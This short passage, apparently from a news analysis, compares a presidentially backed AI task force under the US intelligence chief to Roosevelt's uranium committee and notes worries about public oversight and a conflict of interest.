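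The task force's closest precedent may be Roosevelt's uranium committee, which also had a president's backing but moved slowly. A task force under the head of American intelligence could act faster, but the public might still be unable to judge its work. Clayton's agencies are also potential customers for the models the task force is supposed to consider.
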